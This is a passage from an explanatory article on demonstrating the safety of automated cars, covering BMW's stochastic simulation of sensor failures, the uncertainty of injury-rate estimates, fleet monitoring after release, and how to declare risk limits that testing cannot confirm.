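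Near misses are another source of evidence. Engineers can record how close the car comes to a collision on each trip, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extrapolate to actual collisions. In studies of ordinary driving, the resulting estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less data than counting collisions, but they depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers used. Betschinske and colleagues still regard research on such precursors as particularly important, because engineers also learn from them why the system comes close to failing.

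### BMW's stochastic simulation

Werling and colleagues use the name "approval trap" for the problem of building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving alone. BMW's engineers instead measure the uncertainties of individual components and calculate their combined effect. Applied to a person in the lane, the method has five steps:

1. Engineers use recordings from customers' cars to estimate how speed, position and other conditions vary, and which of them vary together.
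2. They draw conditions at random from these distributions and re-enact the encounters on a test track, where they measure how far away each sensor detects the obstacle.
3. They link the conditions, the sensor errors, the braking errors and the injuries in a Bayesian network.
4. A computer draws a large number of random encounters from the network and calculates the collision speed and the probability of injury in each.
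5. The engineers multiply the average probability of injury by the frequency of the encounter, repeat the calculation for every hazardous scenario, and compare the total with the limit.

In one simulated encounter, the car might be travelling at 50 km/h when the camera detects a person at 24 metres, the lidar at 19 and the radar at 12. Two sensors have to agree, so the car reacts at 19 metres. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it hits the person at about 18 km/h. In the next encounter, the lidar might detect the person three metres earlier, and the car would stop about a metre short of them. With a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe or fatal injuries per hour and one encounter every 10,000 hours, the average probability of such an injury may not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

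The simulation also gives partial credit for late braking, which a pass-or-fail test would not. Engineers can see which factor contributes most to the risk and change the design, as they did when they limited the car's speed relative to the next lane. Once the software exists, they can check a sample of the simulated encounters against how the actual car behaves.

#### How certain the estimate is

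For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 encounters and estimated a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, plus or minus 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This range covers only the randomness of the draws. Ten million draws would make it ten times narrower without adding knowledge about the road. The range from 100,000 draws may also be too narrow to account for rare events, because the sensors' estimated chance of a joint miss is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so that many draws would contain only about one.

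Werling and colleagues handle uncertainty about each component by using the average of the failure rates that are plausible given the data. If a sensor misses nobody in 1,000 encounters, they use a failure probability of about 0.1%, while the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.3%. If all three sensors in their example failed at their upper-bound rates, the vote between them would fail about six times as often as estimated.

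An average suits a boundary that limits the expected number of injuries, because it weights each plausible failure rate by its probability. But it is weaker evidence than a test at 95% confidence. If engineers have seen no failures and their average estimate equals the limit, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above the limit. Werling and colleagues use this weaker kind of evidence when they say that showing a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take two million successful trials. Showing it at 95% confidence would take six million.

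The estimate also covers only the hazards and dependencies that the engineers have modeled. Cautious assumptions help, but Werling and colleagues warn that such assumptions do not always lead to a cautious result. They report that the estimated risk usually falls as a project goes on, then sometimes rises again when real data replace an early assumption.

#### What outsiders can check

Readers of the published framework cannot check whether BMW's car meets its boundary, because Werling and colleagues do not publish the real frequency of each scenario, the sensors' test results or the total risk. They write that the car is operating within expected norms on the road, but give no figures to support this. Readers can still check the formulas and the logic, and compare the human injury rate with public accident statistics.

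An approval authority could also draw its own random conditions for test-track encounters, withhold some recordings from the developers until the final test, and ask the company to rerun the simulation with a higher encounter rate or more shared misses, all without seeing the source code. If the total exceeds the limit when shared misses rise from 5% to 7%, the authority would know which assumption to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an *assurance case*, a structured document that connects each safety claim with its evidence, because outsiders can use it to challenge the argument before a decision. It would be most useful here if it listed every assumption the company had not tested.

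### Monitoring after release

Customers' cars accumulate far more hours of driving than any test fleet. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor cars in use and to check, among other things, whether the risk estimate at release was accurate. Checking the estimate from injuries alone is slow. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 100 hours a year covers 10 million hours a year. If its risk were exactly at the boundary, the fleet would cause one severe or fatal injury every two years on average.

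One injury in a year is little evidence that the car has exceeded the boundary, because a car at the limit would cause at least one injury in 39% of years. Three or more injuries would be strong evidence, because a car at the limit would cause that many in only 1.4% of years. However, a car as dangerous as human drivers, with three times the permitted injury rate, would still cause fewer than three injuries in 81% of years. Over five years, an alarm set at six injuries would detect such a car about three times in four.

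Problems show up sooner in events that happen more often. If needless braking occurred at its limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the fleet would brake needlessly 100 times a year. If a software update raised that rate by half, three months of data would probably be enough to show it. The manufacturer can also check the inputs to its calculation without waiting for someone to be hurt. If the fleet records 3,000 people in its lane in a year instead of the expected 1,000, the permitted rate of braking failures falls to a third, and the manufacturer needs 45,000 test encounters instead of 15,000.

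This kind of monitoring misses some problems. If every sensor fails to detect a person and the car happens not to hit them, the car's data won't show the failure. Manufacturers therefore need police and hospital reports as well as data from the cars.

#### Responding to the evidence

Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency stop that cars in the fleet make on their own. If such stops cluster on one stretch of motorway, criteria set in advance require the company to switch the system off there at once. Companies could set similar rules for other evidence, for example to suspend the whole fleet after three severe or fatal injuries in a year, or to withdraw the latest update if needless braking increases.

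Even a car exactly at the limit would have about a 13% chance of triggering the three-injury rule at least once over ten years. A company might accept this for the sake of public trust, or it might respond to a triggered rule by starting an outside review before suspending the fleet. It has to decide which beforehand, because after a third injury it will be tempted to blame bad luck.

The cause of an injury can also justify action when the number of injuries does not. If the car hits someone in a wheelchair because its training data contained no wheelchairs, every car in the fleet has the same weakness. One such collision in 10 million hours is statistically compatible with the boundary, but the company should exclude the situation or fix the detector. It then has to show again that the requirements are met, because hours driven with the old software count only to the extent that the new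 version behaves the same way.

### Declaring a limit that nobody can demonstrate

On these figures, testing before release cannot show that the boundary of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is met. The fleet of 100,000 cars would have to drive for six years without an injury to show it, and few systems stay unchanged that long.

One could conclude that companies should declare only what they can test. A precise limit may lead the public to believe that somebody has measured the risk, and engineers under pressure can adjust uncertain inputs until the calculated total falls below the limit. If plausible inputs can change the permitted braking failure rate more than a hundredfold, as in the earlier calculation, a total just below the limit is weak evidence that the system meets it.

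But the testable limits are derived from the boundary, even though testing cannot confirm that the car meets it. Without the boundary, nobody could explain why the car may brake needlessly once in 100,000 hours and not once in 1,000. A developer can also use the boundary to show that a design is not safe enough. Three injuries in a year count against the car only because somebody has declared how many to expect, and a simulation that puts the first design at 20 times the limit is useful even if it is wrong by a factor of two, because the design would still be at least 10 times over.

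Starting with a small fleet does not resolve the difficulty, although it limits the harm if the estimate is badly wrong. Ten thousand cars would drive a million hours in a year. If they injured nobody, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 60 times the limit. At that rate, 100,000 cars would severely injure or kill 30 people in the following year. The decision to expand the fleet would therefore still depend mainly on the simulation and the component tests.

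The company should declare the limit and state next to it how much of it is supported by tests. For the traffic-jam car, it could report that 300,000 hours of driving support the limit on needless braking, that 15,000 staged encounters support the limit on missed people, and that it calculated the total injury rate by assuming 5% shared misses. An authority could then approve a fleet of a certain size on that evidence and require more evidence before the fleet grows. If a company can neither derive a testable requirement from its limit nor count the harm afterwards, the limit does not constrain the system, and the authority should instead restrict where and how people use it.
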